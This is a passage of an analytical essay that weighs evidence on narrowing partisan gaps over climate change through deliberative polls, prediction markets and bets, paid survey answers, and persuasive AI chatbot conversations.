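*America in One Room*, an article on the German citizens' assembly site Bürgerrat, reports that the share of participants who agreed that people are causing climate change rose from 65.6% to 76.5% after deliberation. Among Republicans it rose from 35% to 54%. If 30% of the participants were Republicans, agreement among everyone else rose from about 79% to 86%, and the gap between the two groups fell from about 44 points to 32.

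A reduction of 12 points is much larger than the effects of messages. In the Yale ad campaign, the corresponding gap between Republicans and Democrats fell by one point, and the most persuasive message in the registered report raised belief by about three points without narrowing the gap. The poll's figures are before-and-after percentages with no control group, but outside events in those few weeks are unlikely to have moved Republicans by 19 points.

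The reasons people changed are less clear. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* shows that people whose worry and belief rose also moved further toward climate action, and that this link was stronger among participants. Fishkin's team treats worry and belief as causes of the change in policy views. But the researchers did not randomize worry or belief, so the analysis has the same weakness that Kahan found in the gateway belief model. A participant who came to like a policy for some other reason, such as jobs in wind power, might then have reported more worry.

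### What the follow-up measured

Fishkin's team surveyed both groups again in October 2022, just before the midterm elections. The published analysis concentrates on whether climate mattered more to participants when they chose between the parties. It does not report whether the gap in their policy views had stayed narrower. At a Stanford webinar on the results soon after the event, someone asked the organizers whether people return to their old opinions once they are back in their usual surroundings. The organizers answered, "They do what you say to some degree."

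In the 2022 survey, people rated how important climate was to their vote and said which party they wanted to control Congress. Among those who called climate the most important issue, participants were 10% more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress, while among those who called it unimportant, they were 23% less likely. Ratings of crime and democracy, which the event did not cover, showed no such difference. Fishkin's team concludes that deliberation made people vote more in line with their views on climate.

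That may be right, but the comparison could produce this pattern even if no vote had changed. Suppose 40 out of every 100 controls call climate unimportant, and 12 of the 40 (30%) want a Democratic Congress. Now suppose participants start out the same, but the weekend persuades 10 of their 40 that climate is important, and 8 of those 10 already preferred Democrats. Only 4 of the remaining 30 (13%) want a Democratic Congress, far below the 30% among controls, although everyone prefers the same party as before. The questions on crime and democracy can't be used to check for this problem, because the weekend gave people no reason to change how important they considered those issues.

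Even if this effect is real, it would not narrow the gap between the parties. Linking votes more closely to climate opinions is good for democratic accountability, but it could also sort worried and skeptical voters more neatly into opposite parties.

### Two half-built reactors

When Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017, his party opposed nuclear power, but two reactors were already about half built. Stopping would have wasted the money already spent and forced the country to import more fossil fuel. Moon appointed a committee to hold a national deliberative poll on whether to continue. Fishkin, whose team had worked with South Korean researchers before, told Salon that opinion moved sharply in favor of building the reactors, and that they are now built.

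The result contradicted the governing party's known position, so it is hard to argue that the government designed the process to get the answer it wanted. It also let the president change course without simply abandoning a promise. However, Fishkin gives no figures and does not say whether supporters of different parties moved closer together. A decision like this needs a majority, which can form even if the gap between parties stays the same or grows.

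Fishkin also describes eight polls in Texas, each for a different utility company, on how the state should meet its growing demand for electricity. The share of participants willing to pay more each month for wind power because it was clean rose from 52% to 84% on average. State regulators then approved large investments in wind, and by 2007 Texas had more wind power than any other state. The polls may well have helped, but Texas is also very windy, which would probably have attracted investors without them.

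### The prediction that groups become more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have predicted a different result from political discussion. His "law of group polarization" holds that after discussion, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view the group already leaned toward. He gives two reasons. If seven members consider a risk serious and three do not, the group will probably hear more arguments for taking it seriously, which gives even a fair-minded listener reason to move that way. People also compare themselves with others and shift toward the majority to fit in.

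Fishkin answers that a deliberative poll is designed to block both mechanisms. Balanced briefings and opposing experts supply arguments the group might miss. Random assignment mixes people who would rarely talk to each other, and moderators must raise the arguments on each side without revealing their own views. In 2019, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Social pressure should matter less because people give their final opinions in private. Fishkin contrasts this with juries and citizens' assemblies, whose members must agree on a verdict or recommendation.

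He also draws on psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between reasoning toward a preferred conclusion and reasoning aimed at accuracy. People try harder to be accurate when they expect to explain their judgments to others and think those judgments will matter. Participants in a deliberative poll meet both conditions, because they have to defend their views to a dozen strangers and the poll is meant to inform the country.

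The polls partly support Fishkin. In 2019 the parties ended closer together on most of the polarized proposals, although one party sometimes moved further in its own direction. Democrats became more opposed to reducing refugee admissions, for example, but Republicans shifted even more in the same direction, so the gap narrowed. On the Green New Deal and on oil and gas, the gap grew slightly. But the overall convergence does not refute Sunstein, because his law concerns the lean of the group, and most groups in these polls contained members of both parties. On climate, the participants as a whole already leaned toward action in 2021, and their support for net-zero emissions by 2050 rose from 54% before the discussions to 66% afterwards, as Sunstein's law would predict. If Republicans were moving toward a majority view that they heard from most of their group, the party gap would shrink for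 the same reason that a like-minded group becomes more extreme.

Other results from 2019 are harder to explain this way. *America in One Room* (2022), a case study in Participedia's online collection on public participation, reports that average support among all participants for a $15 minimum wage fell from 6.0 to 4.6 on the ten-point scale, from mild support to mild opposition. Average support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal status fell from 5.4 to 3.7. The discussions reversed the group's lean in both cases, so participants must have been responding to something other than the initial majority.

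Random assignment to small groups offers a way to test this for climate. By chance, some groups must have included more Republicans than others. If people followed the majority around them, participants in those groups should have moved less toward climate action than those in groups with many Democrats. If they responded to the briefing and the experts, which were the same for everyone, the makeup of the group should have mattered little.

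### Who came, and who wrote the briefing

In deliberative polls, the comparison between participants and controls is weaker than in a randomized experiment. In 2019, NORC randomly divided a sample of registered voters into two groups, and 2,741 people in one and 1,101 in the other answered the first questionnaire. The 526 people who went to Dallas came from those among the 2,741 who were willing to go, so about one in five took part. In the control group, which only had to fill in questionnaires, 77% answered the second one. In 2021, participants and controls were two independent samples from the same panel, and the researchers weighted them to make them comparable.

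People also choose whether to join the panel. NORC (2020) reports a 34% response rate for recruitment to AmeriSpeak. Combined with the one-in-five figure from 2019, this suggests that very roughly one in fifteen of the people NORC approaches would end up at such an event. People willing to spend a weekend talking politics with strangers may be unusually curious or open to persuasion, even if they match the country on age, education and party.

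Fishkin and colleagues looked for such differences in the 2019 data. Before the event, participants and controls were about equally likely to say that people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons. They did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. They also had similar demographics and party membership, and this remained true among those who answered the later surveys, so uneven dropout probably didn't cause the difference in voting. Other data from the same poll, however, show that before the discussions, Republicans who went to Dallas rated their own party 67 out of 100 on average, while Republican controls rated it 71. That gap may be chance, but it is what one would expect if less committed partisans were more willing to come.

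Selection matters much less for the change over the weekend than for the difference in votes a year later. Researchers compared each group's answers after the weekend with its own earlier answers, and controls hardly moved, so the change among participants is real even if they were easier to persuade than most people. The difference in votes, however, could exist because participants were less attached to Trump from the start. The claim that the whole public would reach the same conclusions after deliberating depends on the four in five who stayed home responding like those who came.

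Researchers could solve part of the problem by inviting people first and then randomly choosing which of those who accept will attend. Both groups would then consist of people who had accepted. This would cost more and disappoint some people, but the comparison would be as good as in an ordinary experiment. It still wouldn't show how people who decline invitations would respond.

Concealing the topic helps to avoid a sample of enthusiasts. Fishkin contrasts this approach with the French citizens' convention on climate, which sent 400,000 text messages to find 150 members and did not measure their opinions beforehand. But concealment may have worked less well in 2021. People answered a questionnaire with 72 questions about climate and energy before accepting, so many could probably guess the weekend's topic.

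The briefing materials matter at least as much as the sample, because all participants read the same ones. In 2019, experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the materials for balance. The 15 committee members held a range of political views, but they included Norman Bradburn, who helped analyze the results, and Bruce Ackerman, who had written a book with Fishkin proposing a national holiday for deliberation.

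The 2021 briefing book presented arguments for and against each proposal, including a carbon tax and a ban on gasoline cars, but the event started from the premise that climate change was a problem to solve. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the poll, describes its subject as ways "to help achieve Net Zero," the point at which the country no longer adds greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. In the book's welcome letter, Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy (2021) told participants they would discuss "the choices America faces for confronting our climate problems." The science may entirely justify starting from that premise, but the rise in worry and belief among Republicans could come partly from the agenda, and not only from weighing both sides.

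In each poll, all participants also heard the same expert panels. If one expert was unusually persuasive about wind power, that expert reached several hundred people, and the researchers would have counted the result as an effect of deliberation. Separating the two effects would take several events with different panels and briefings, not more participants. Ideally, teams that disagree about climate policy would write the briefings. Fishkin's team has run many deliberative polls on other topics, but the people who designed and organized these two also wrote the team's published analyses of them.

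### Does it matter that opinions fade?

Fishkin's team argues that the reversal by July 2020 does not make the 2019 poll a failure, because a deliberative poll is a form of public consultation. It shows a government what a cross-section of the public thinks while the issues are fresh and people have considered both sides. Afterwards, participants' memories fade, they return to their usual news and friends, and some change their minds back. On this view, the recommendation participants made at the end of the weekend is still the best-informed one available, just as a jury's verdict stands even if the jurors later forget the evidence.

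The argument works when someone acts on the result. The South Korean government needed advice on two reactors at a particular moment, so the participants did not need to hold the same opinion a year later. The argument is weaker if people changed back because they had heard good counterarguments that the briefing left out. A government can't tell from fading alone whether its advisers forgot what they had learned or learned something new. It would help to ask participants in the follow-up why they had changed back and to test whether they still remembered the main arguments.

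Fishkin's team also takes seriously an objection from the political theorist Cristina Lafont. If deliberation changes participants' minds a great deal, most citizens will disagree with the result and have no obvious reason to feel that a few hundred strangers represented them. In polarized countries, the losing side might well distrust the process too.

Fishkin and colleagues admit that the fading of these effects is a serious problem for their larger hope of a more deliberative society. It is the central problem for anyone who wants to narrow the party gap over climate. Even if the 12-point reduction in the gap on human causes were permanent, it would apply only to people who took part. If one in every hundred American adults, more than two million people, spent a weekend this way, the national gap would fall by about a tenth of a point.

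To include more people, the team uses an automated moderator, which can run any number of groups without the need to train thousands of human moderators. Participants in 2021 rated the software at least as highly as earlier participants had rated human moderators. It makes deliberation cheaper for the organizers, but each participant must still spend the same 12 hours. Because the effects of deliberation can fade, Ackerman and Fishkin proposed holding the discussions nationwide shortly before a national election, so that people would vote while the arguments were still fresh.

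## Betting on climate and other disputed facts

Betting requires less of political opponents than deliberation, which takes a weekend of hearing each other out. They need only agree on an event, a date and a source that will settle who was right. Bettors also lose money if they are wrong, whereas people lose almost nothing by holding a mistaken opinion about the climate. In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Supporters of climate betting hope that the risk of losing money will make partisans look harder at the evidence, and that the outcomes will then persuade the losers.

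### Why both sides take the bet

Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if next year is the warmest on record. A worried trader puts the chance at 60% and a doubtful trader puts it at 20%. The worried trader buys the contract and expects to gain 0.60 × $1 − $0.40, or 20 cents. The doubtful trader sells it, collects 40 cents and expects to pay out 0.20 × $1, which also leaves 20 cents. Each expects to profit, although whatever one wins the other loses. They would both accept any price between 20 and 60 cents, and their expected gains would always add up to 40 cents, the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the $1 payout.

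The more two people disagree, the more each expects to gain from a bet, so someone who turns down generous odds may not fully believe what they say. They may also dislike gambling or doubt that the other side will pay. Trades don't always reveal beliefs either. According to a post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, climate futures would let people who are vulnerable to warming insure against it, so a farmer might buy a contract on a hot year even at a price that seems too high.

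A single result is only moderate evidence about who was right, so the loser can reasonably blame bad luck. An observer who at first finds the two traders equally believable should move to 75% confidence in the worried trader's figure if the record falls (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)), and to 33% if it doesn't (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8)). After ten separate bets like this one, with six records, the observer should be 98% confident in the worried trader's figure, and bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for the other trader's losses.

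### A market of simulated traders

Nay, M. Van der Linden and Gilligan (2016), in *Betting and Belief*, simulated how years of such bets might change opinion. Half of the simulated traders began with the theory that carbon dioxide drives global temperature, and half with the theory that the sun does. The traders bet on temperatures up to six years ahead and updated their forecasts with each year's data. At the end of each six-year round, each trader compared their wealth with that of the richest trader in their social network. If that neighbor was richer, the trader might adopt the neighbor's theory, though more ideological traders were less likely to switch.

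In a market that Nay and colleagues simulated, the share of traders who held the true theory rose from 50% to 75% in about 12 years. The same rise took 18 to 24 years when traders mostly knew people who agreed with them. The share rose whichever theory the researchers made true, which they hoped might reassure skeptics that nobody had rigged the market.

Nay and colleagues also ran the market on real temperatures, with betting from 1931 to 2014. The traders converged on the solar theory until the early 1970s, then on carbon dioxide. Nay and colleagues regard this as a sign that the market works, because greenhouse gases did not begin to dominate natural variation until about then. The result also means that traders can spend decades converging on the wrong explanation.

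The simulation can't show that betting changes minds, because it assumes that betting does. The traders could change theories only by copying a richer neighbor. Nay and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not compare the result with a world without a market. Real people who lose bets can decide that they were unlucky or that the thermometers are wrong, instead of changing their minds.

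### Real people, $20 each

Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023), in *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming*, ran two experiments with real money. The first had 143 Americans, about half of whom said global warming was happening and half that it was not. From September to November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the participants traded climate contracts with each other using $20 from the researchers. A bet took effect only when someone took the other side. The control group did nothing between the two surveys.

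The estimated average effect of betting on concern about climate change was almost exactly zero, but it was very imprecise. Cerf and colleagues report a standard error of 0.015 points on a seven-point scale, which doesn't fit their t value of −0.04. That t value implies a standard error of about 0.13, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase of a tenth of a point.

Concern rose more among people who won more bets, by about 0.07 points for every ten extra wins. The accepted manuscript, *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, also reported that concern fell among those who bet badly, but the published version leaves this out. The link between winning and concern was equally strong among believers and skeptics. Learning from the outcomes does not easily explain this, since a skeptic who wins by betting against a heat record has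 no new reason to worry. Winning may have put people in a better mood about the subject. Wins were not randomly assigned, so the people who won more may also have differed in other ways.

The second experiment, in August 2022, was larger and better controlled. The market ran for 35 days, though participants had expected four weeks. Each day they received one new question, such as whether California would have more than 5,500 wildfires by August 8, along with the source that would settle it. They could bet up to $1 on yes or no, or abstain. The control group bet under the same rules on questions about sports and entertainment. Of the 1,005 people who started, 664 bet often enough to stay in the analysis, 356 of them in the climate market.

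| Outcome | Effect of the climate market | In standard deviations | Larger for people who won more? | Different by ideology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (7-point scale) | +0.12 | 0.08 | No | No |
| Support for climate action (7-point scale) | +0.13 | 0.09 | No | Larger among conservatives |
| Knowledge (20 questions) | +1.6 correct answers | 0.52 | Yes | No |

"Concern" here is the average of answers to four questions, on whether climate change is happening, whether people cause it, how much risk it poses and whether it is a scam, so it combines belief with perceived risk. The effect on concern has a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.21 points. The effect is 0.08 standard deviations, which matches the average that Rode and colleagues found for climate messages. Most of those messages take a few minutes to read, while this intervention took five weeks.

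The gain in knowledge was much larger, though the final test covered the kind of climate facts that people in the climate market had spent five weeks looking up. I suspect this studying, rather than the outcomes of the bets, changed their attitudes. Almost all the early bets resolved the way a climate skeptic would have predicted, because the researchers had set the thresholds too high. Participants then bet more cautiously, but their concern still rose, when it should have fallen if they were learning mainly from the outcomes.

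### Did the gap close?

The first experiment provided no evidence that betting narrowed the gap in concern between believers and skeptics. Concern rose slightly more among believers, by 0.14 points, which would widen the gap, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the effect on support for climate action grew by 0.077 points with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale. A conservative at 6 would gain about 0.3 points more than a liberal at 2, which would narrow the gap meaningfully, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.6. Cerf and colleagues tested whether each of their three effects varied with winnings, ideology and initial concern. With nine tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than a third of the time. They write in their discussion that *concern*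 shifted more among conservatives in various conditions, but the only significant difference they report is in support for action.

The sample also leaves out 615 of the 1,620 people who passed the attention checks, because they had already given the highest or nearly the highest possible answers on concern. Most of them were probably liberals. In the whole population, the gap would narrow slightly, because these people's answers would have little or no room to rise. If half of Democrats and a tenth of Republicans were at the ceiling and everyone else gained 0.12 points, Democrats would rise by 0.06 and Republicans by 0.11, so the gap would shrink by 0.05 points out of 7.

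The results seem to show a small parallel shift, and possibly some narrowing on policy, but even the shift needs confirming. The researchers dropped a third of the participants after assigning them to a market, mostly because they had bet too little or skipped the final survey. People were more likely to quit a market whose subject bored them, so those who remained in the climate and sports markets may have differed in their interest in the climate. The researchers did no later follow-up, and many of the bets were about the weather rather than the climate. Cerf and colleagues call for a longer, larger replication, but nobody appears to have published one.

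In the bets themselves, conservatives were only slightly less likely than liberals to bet on the outcomes that fit climate science, with a correlation of −0.10, and they won just as often. This is partly because how many fires California will have is a much less political question than whether people cause global warming. People may also answer differently when money depends on the answer.

A much larger market provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyzes 1.14 billion transactions on Polymarket, an online prediction market. Among the accounts that bet the most, those that had backed only Trump and those that had backed only Harris spread their other bets across subjects in similar ways. The difference was larger among smaller accounts. But the biggest bettors may be professional traders who never bet out of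 loyalty, and the study measures which subjects people bet on rather than what they believe.

### Paying for correct answers

Political scientists have tested more directly how money affects partisan answers, by paying people for correct ones. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008 about the unemployment rate, the federal debt, the price of gas and similar facts. A randomly chosen group earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer. George W. Bush was president, so Democrats had a motive to make the economy look worse than it was and Republicans to make it look better.

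Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were errors that favored their own party and 28.1% were errors that did not, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the bias fell to 6.1 points. The standard error of this reduction is 2.6 points, so the true reduction could be from almost nothing to about 10 points.

In the 2008 survey, a third group earned nothing but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. This appeal worked about as well as money. Mentioning President Bush in the questions increased the bias and roughly halved the effects of both the money and the appeal, although both changes could have been due to chance.

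Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for correct answers. According to Prior and colleagues' summary, payment cut the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. Also paying people who admitted that they didn't know reduced the difference further. Many partisans apparently have no firm belief about such facts and give whatever answer suits their side.

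Paying people for correct answers changes what they say, but researchers disagree about why. People may know the truth but hide it to cheer for their party, in which case payment exposes their real beliefs. Or they may make up an answer on the spot, and payment makes them think a little harder. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, considers it largely unresolved whether people report beliefs they already hold or construct their answers during the survey. Payment might also hide a sincere belief. For example, a Republican who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures would do best to give the official number, because researchers will pay for that answer.

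The data from Prior and colleagues give some support to the first reading. Incentives worked best on the people who knew the most about politics and made no difference to those who knew little, as we would expect if payment draws out facts that people already have. Knowledgeable partisans gave the most biased answers without incentives, but not with them. In 2012, Kahan and colleagues similarly found that the cultural gap over climate risk was widest among the people who knew the most science. Some of that gap may therefore reflect how people answer surveys, but Kahan's study didn't pay participants for correct answers, and a risk rating has no correct answer.

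Other tests found much less cheerleading. The political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for correct predictions about the economy after Trump won the presidency. Nobody could look up the answer or guess which official figure the researchers would use, so this "betting on the future" design avoids the problem of Republicans who distrust the statistics. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that Republicans without an incentive rated the economy 0.44 standard deviations more positively than Democrats did, and that a $2 incentive reduced the gap only to 0.38. This reduction was not statistically significant, and Graham concludes that the partisan gap was mostly genuine.

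Payment may therefore reduce disagreement about the past much more than disagreement about the future, because a person can know an awkward fact about the past and decline to say it. Most disputes over risk are about the future. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, also warn that commentators have used this research to dismiss unwelcome polls, sometimes claiming more than the researchers did.

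Even where payment works, it narrows the gap in the beliefs people report. If their actual beliefs were already that close, payment changed nobody's mind, though it is still useful to learn that the two sides disagree less than the polls suggest.

### What the losers did

The most famous bet on an environmental question did not settle the bettors' argument. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them plentiful. They bet on the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals, which Ehrlich and two colleagues chose. By 1990 the world had about 800 million more people, but the metals were cheaper, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

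Ehrlich did not concede the larger point. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets, on trends such as rising temperatures and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he did not think those trends measured human welfare. So each man wanted to bet only on the quantities his own theory was about. Ehrlich could also reasonably argue that metal prices swing widely and that he would have won over some other decades.

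Climate bets have run into the same difficulty over terms. In 2007 the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong challenged Al Gore to a bet about future temperatures, forecasting no change himself. He told Econlib (2007), an economics site, that the bet was "about the size of the forecast errors, not about direction." If the rival forecast was a rise of 0.3 degrees and the actual rise was 0.14, Armstrong would miss by 0.14 and the rival by 0.16, so Armstrong would win even though the planet had warmed.

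The climate scientist James Annan and the economist Chris Hope also won bets against people who doubted global warming, as Skeptical Science's *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* describes. According to a reader's comment under the article, Annan had accepted odds of 4 to 1, staking four times what he could win. Such a bet makes sense only for someone at least 80% sure of being right. The same reader thought that losing a sum like Hope's £1,000 would teach skeptics nothing, because they had far more money to gain from the fossil fuel industry. That accusation is unproven, but losing a bet is minor compared with losing a reputation built on doubt, and the losers seem rarely to change their minds in public.

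Scientists who accept that people are warming the planet can also be slow to give up a failed forecast. In 2008 the climate scientist Mojib Latif and colleagues forecast that natural variation in the oceans would hold back warming for about a decade. Scientists at RealClimate publicly offered to bet against it. After the forecast failed for its first period, Latif told a German newspaper that a few years of warming did not count against the study, but promised to admit the failure if the forecast still looked wrong in 2015. When the RealClimate scientists showed him the results that year, he answered that the forecast had been an experimental product, meant mainly to shake up the scientific community (RealClimate, 2015).

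Some bets about AI have also been resolved. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed on record about whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it. This favors Yudkowsky, but with forecasts of 16% and 8%, an observer who had trusted them equally should raise their confidence in his view only from 50% to 67%.

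At least one bettor has clearly changed his mind. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by 2029, after ChatGPT had done badly on one of them. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan wrote that this had convinced him the technology was real. Unlike most partisans, he had chosen the test that could prove him wrong, and he graded it himself, which left little room to dispute the result.

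These anecdotes involve people who bet in public, who tend to be unusually committed to their views. A public bet might still persuade the audience, who have less to lose by changing their minds, but the experiments above measured only the bettors.

### A bet that cannot pay

Betting fails when the disputed event would kill the bettors. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless even to a buyer who is certain extinction is coming, because nobody will be alive to pay or to spend the money. Its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed, so it could not be used to estimate the risk.

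A pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction cannot collect, so in 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky tried paying the pessimist in advance. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Caplan does not. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at p receives $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p). The pessimist's side is therefore attractive to someone who thinks p is above 50%, and the other side to someone who thinks it is below.

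The bet is in effect a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year after inflation. If he had savings earning 3% above inflation, he could have spent $100 of them in 2017 and given up the $147 they would have become by 2030. The bet costs him $200 instead. Both costs matter only if the world survives, so the bet is the worse choice however likely he thinks extinction is. It makes financial sense only for a pessimist who has no savings and can't borrow at a lower rate. Someone might also accept it to make a point, so a pessimist's willingness or refusal to bet is weak evidence of what they believe.

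Larger stakes would also make trust a problem. Caplan had to trust Yudkowsky to repay the money 13 years later. If two strangers bet $100,000, the optimist would want the pessimist to set the repayment aside with a third party. But the pessimist's only reason to take the bet is to spend the money before the world ends, and this arrangement would prevent that.

The outcome would also be poor evidence. If everyone is alive in 2030, an observer who had been evenly split between a 50% and a 1% chance of extinction should become about 66% confident in the 1% figure. That update is reasonable, but nobody would be left to make the opposite one, so the only result anyone can observe favors the optimist.

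A more workable approach is to bet on earlier events that the two sides expect to turn out differently. Forecasting tournaments on AI do this with many questions at once. Finding such events is harder than it sounds. If both the optimist and the pessimist expect AI systems to become much more capable, a bet on the next mathematics competition will not settle their disagreement about extinction.

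## Conversations with AI chatbots

A chatbot can ask people for their reasons and respond to them, which a fixed message cannot do. This could matter a great deal, because people doubt the same claim for many different reasons. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation about climate change. The most common answer, that it has natural causes, came from only 15%, so a message rebutting that claim would not address the main reservation of the other 85%. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies.

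Unlike the software that moderated the 2021 deliberative poll, the chatbots in most of these experiments argue for one side.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, first tested the method on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against that person's evidence in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

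Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first of two experiments, and 12.3 points more in the second. Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and belief had not significantly recovered. If everyone who dropped out had returned to their old view, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

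The published effect sizes, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, overstate the advantage of chatbot conversations over other methods. Only people who rated their theory at 50 or above took part, so their answers varied much less than a whole population's would. With a standard deviation of 25 points, which is typical of climate beliefs, the effects would be about 0.7 and 0.5, still several times the effect of a consensus message on belief.

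In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on about 2,100 people, in which belief still fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months. Outside researchers have also reproduced the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students did so in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

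### Facts or conversation

The effect might come from the facts, the back-and-forth, or people's respect for a machine that seems neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing one element at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment, compared with only 3.8 points for a chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the chat as a debate, made no detectable difference, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

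In the second experiment, some people read only one message, which the AI had written in reply to their own reasons. This had about 79% of the effect of a conversation (interval 58% to 101%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from facts that answer people's particular reasons, and the conversation itself seems to add little.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot on people who held conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Participants were recruited within days of each event. The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than a static, generic list of the known facts.

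Neither paper found a reliable difference between the parties, though in *Just the Facts* the effect was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, with a confidence interval from 10 points smaller to 1 point larger. Conspiracy theories are also a poor test of the polarization gap, because in most of these experiments each participant rated a different statement.

### Climate skeptics

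Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 1,947 people with reservations about climate change to discuss those reservations with a chatbot, chat about something irrelevant, or receive a fixed message about the scientific consensus. The chatbot substantially weakened people's reservations, while the consensus message did not. Both made general attitudes slightly more favorable to climate action, but the chatbot had a larger effect, especially on willingness to make sacrifices. It also had a larger effect on donations to a climate charity, which none of the ten messages in the registered report increased.

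About 35% to 40% of the chatbot's effect remained after a month, making it much less durable than the effect on conspiracy theories. One possible reason is that climate skeptics keep hearing counterarguments from politicians and the news, while few people are reminded daily of a theory about the moon landing.

The conversations probably did not narrow the partisan gap. Republicans' reservations weakened, but less than those of Democrats and independents. The comparison is inexact because feeling overwhelmed, as a Democrat might, is a different kind of reservation from attributing warming to the sun, as a Republican might. Still, if attitudes followed the same pattern, giving everyone the chatbot would widen the gap.

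*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports weaker results from two experiments that included only climate skeptics, 949 in one and 333 in the other. After short conversations with ChatGPT, participants were less confident in their skeptical views and slightly more willing to act. But the effects on skepticism were inconsistent between the experiments and did not last. Extending the conversations from three rounds to six did not increase the effects.

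Treating only skeptics narrows a partisan gap when one party has more of them, even if skeptics in both parties respond equally. Suppose half of Republicans and a tenth of Democrats are skeptics, and a conversation raises every skeptic's belief by 5 points out of 100. The Republican average rises by 2.5 points and the Democratic average by 0.5, so the gap shrinks by 2 points. If the effect faded as it did in Czarnek and colleagues' study, the reduction would be about 0.7 points after a month, or 0.07 if only one skeptic in ten agreed to talk.

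Chatbots have an advantage over advertisers because they can ask what someone thinks before deciding whether to argue. But skeptics have to start the conversation, and outside an experiment nobody pays them to. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,201 people who were already concerned about the climate. Talking to a climate chatbot corrected their mistakes about which actions help most and made them more willing to take those actions. If concerned people are the ones who choose to ask chatbots about climate, everyday use would widen the gap between them and skeptics.

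### Vaccines

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in their trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, by comparing a chatbot with good public health leaflets. They studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, or who did not know whether their children had been vaccinated. Some parents talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot that had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. Others read their government's leaflet or received no message.

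The leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message. The chatbot raised it by 0.48, or by 0.33 when the researchers told it to write short, chatty replies. After 45 days, the leaflet still had a modest effect, but neither version of the chatbot did. No group reported more vaccinations.

Tailoring seems to have added no benefit here. Parents may share a fairly small set of worries about a vaccine, so one good leaflet can cover most of them, whereas believers in conspiracy theories cite evidence that varies widely from person to person. Parents in the chatbot groups were more likely to drop out, which makes the comparison less certain.

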